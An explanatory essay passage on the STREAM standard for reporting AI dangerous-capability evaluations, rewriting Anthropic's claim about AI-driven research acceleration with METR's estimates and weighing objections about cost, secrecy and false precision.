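The claim needs an expiry date because tools and methods improve after release. STREAM asks developers to predict how much a model's performance might rise with better elicitation over the following three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights. Developers can use that prediction to schedule the next test.

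### A vague claim rewritten

The claim that Anthropic's measures "do not show" a twofold acceleration would be accurate whether the data showed a smaller one or couldn't settle the question. METR's figures from November make it possible to write the claim in full.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The growth rate of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, divided by the earlier rate, counting only the increase that AI caused |
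| Population | Anthropic's models up to October 2026, including unreleased ones, on well-defined tasks |
| Threshold and its source | 2, from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5. "Sustained" still needs a definition, such as six months |
| Null hypothesis | The AI-attributable factor is 2 or more |
| Design | A comparison of two periods at one company, with no control group |
| Elicitation | Ordinary use of AI by Anthropic's staff, so the figure doesn't show how much faster research could go |
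| Estimate | 1.9 in total, and about 1.7 from AI |
| Upper bound (97.5%) | 2.8 in total, and about 2.4 from AI |
| Assumptions | AI caused 80% of the increase, the index tracks real progress, and the earlier rate was not unusually low |
| Verdict | Undecided |

The full version also shows what would change the verdict. If AI causes 80% of the increase, an AI-attributable factor of 2 corresponds to a total factor of 2.25. The verdict would become "below" if the upper bound on the total fell below 2.25, and "above" if the lower bound rose above it. Anthropic wrote its claim in September, before METR had finished, so the verdict is not a judgement on what the company knew then.

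### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, and a longer form means more work. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden small. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and supply a three-page template. Testers should already know most of what the model statement contains, such as the number of trials and the model version. Building hundreds of independent tasks or recruiting a control group is expensive, but the statement doesn't require a large test. A developer with a small test can report a high upper bound and the verdict "undecided".

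That verdict may be the one developers most want to avoid, since it can lead to delays or stricter safeguards. But these consequences come from the lack of evidence, which vaguer wording would only hide. STREAM accepts an easier option for smaller developers, who can show that their model scores lower than a more capable model from another company. This supports "below the threshold" only if someone has shown that the more capable model is itself below it.

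Secrecy is a stronger objection, because some details would help attackers and others would help competitors. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning. STREAM would accept an example with the dangerous parts blacked out. If details are too sensitive to publish at all, STREAM lets the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms them in the report.

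In METR's work at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would reveal commercial secrets and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its own policy.

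McCandlish's argument is reasonable for hiding how Anthropic speeds up its research, but much weaker for hiding a threshold, an estimate or an upper bound, and METR was able to publish its estimate of 1.9 with an interval. METR acknowledges that the public still has to trust its reading of the hidden evidence more than is ideal. In biology, even a success rate can be sensitive if it reveals which step of an attack a model helps with most. In that case, a government institute could check the full statement and publish only the verdict, the expiry date and the general type of evidence.

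The third objection is that exact numbers give a false impression of certainty. In the invented example, the upper bound of 1.5% depends on the assumption that the test brings out half of the true success rate. If it brings out only a quarter, the bound is 3% and the verdict changes to "undecided". The developer can address this by reporting that the verdict changes when the test brings out about 38% of the true rate. Someone who thinks the test brought out less than that should not accept the claim. METR similarly gave a range of 1.3 to 3 alongside the narrower statistical interval, to allow for doubts that the interval doesn't cover.

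Some capabilities are also hard to reduce to a number. thezvi says that Anthropic's decisions about thresholds come down to "vibes", although he thinks most of them are good. Experts may well be better than any benchmark at recognising whether a model could help design a new weapon. A developer that relies on their judgement can still set a decision rule in advance. In STREAM's example, one condition is that more than half of an expert panel considers stronger safeguards necessary. STREAM also asks developers to report notable disagreements, and its example describes a safety team in which three of the eight core members dissented.

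A developer can still choose to measure a quantity that is easy to keep low. A precise upper bound on an irrelevant success rate would be more misleading than frank expert opinion. People outside the company should therefore review the quantity, the population and the threshold before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which choices would favour the developer.
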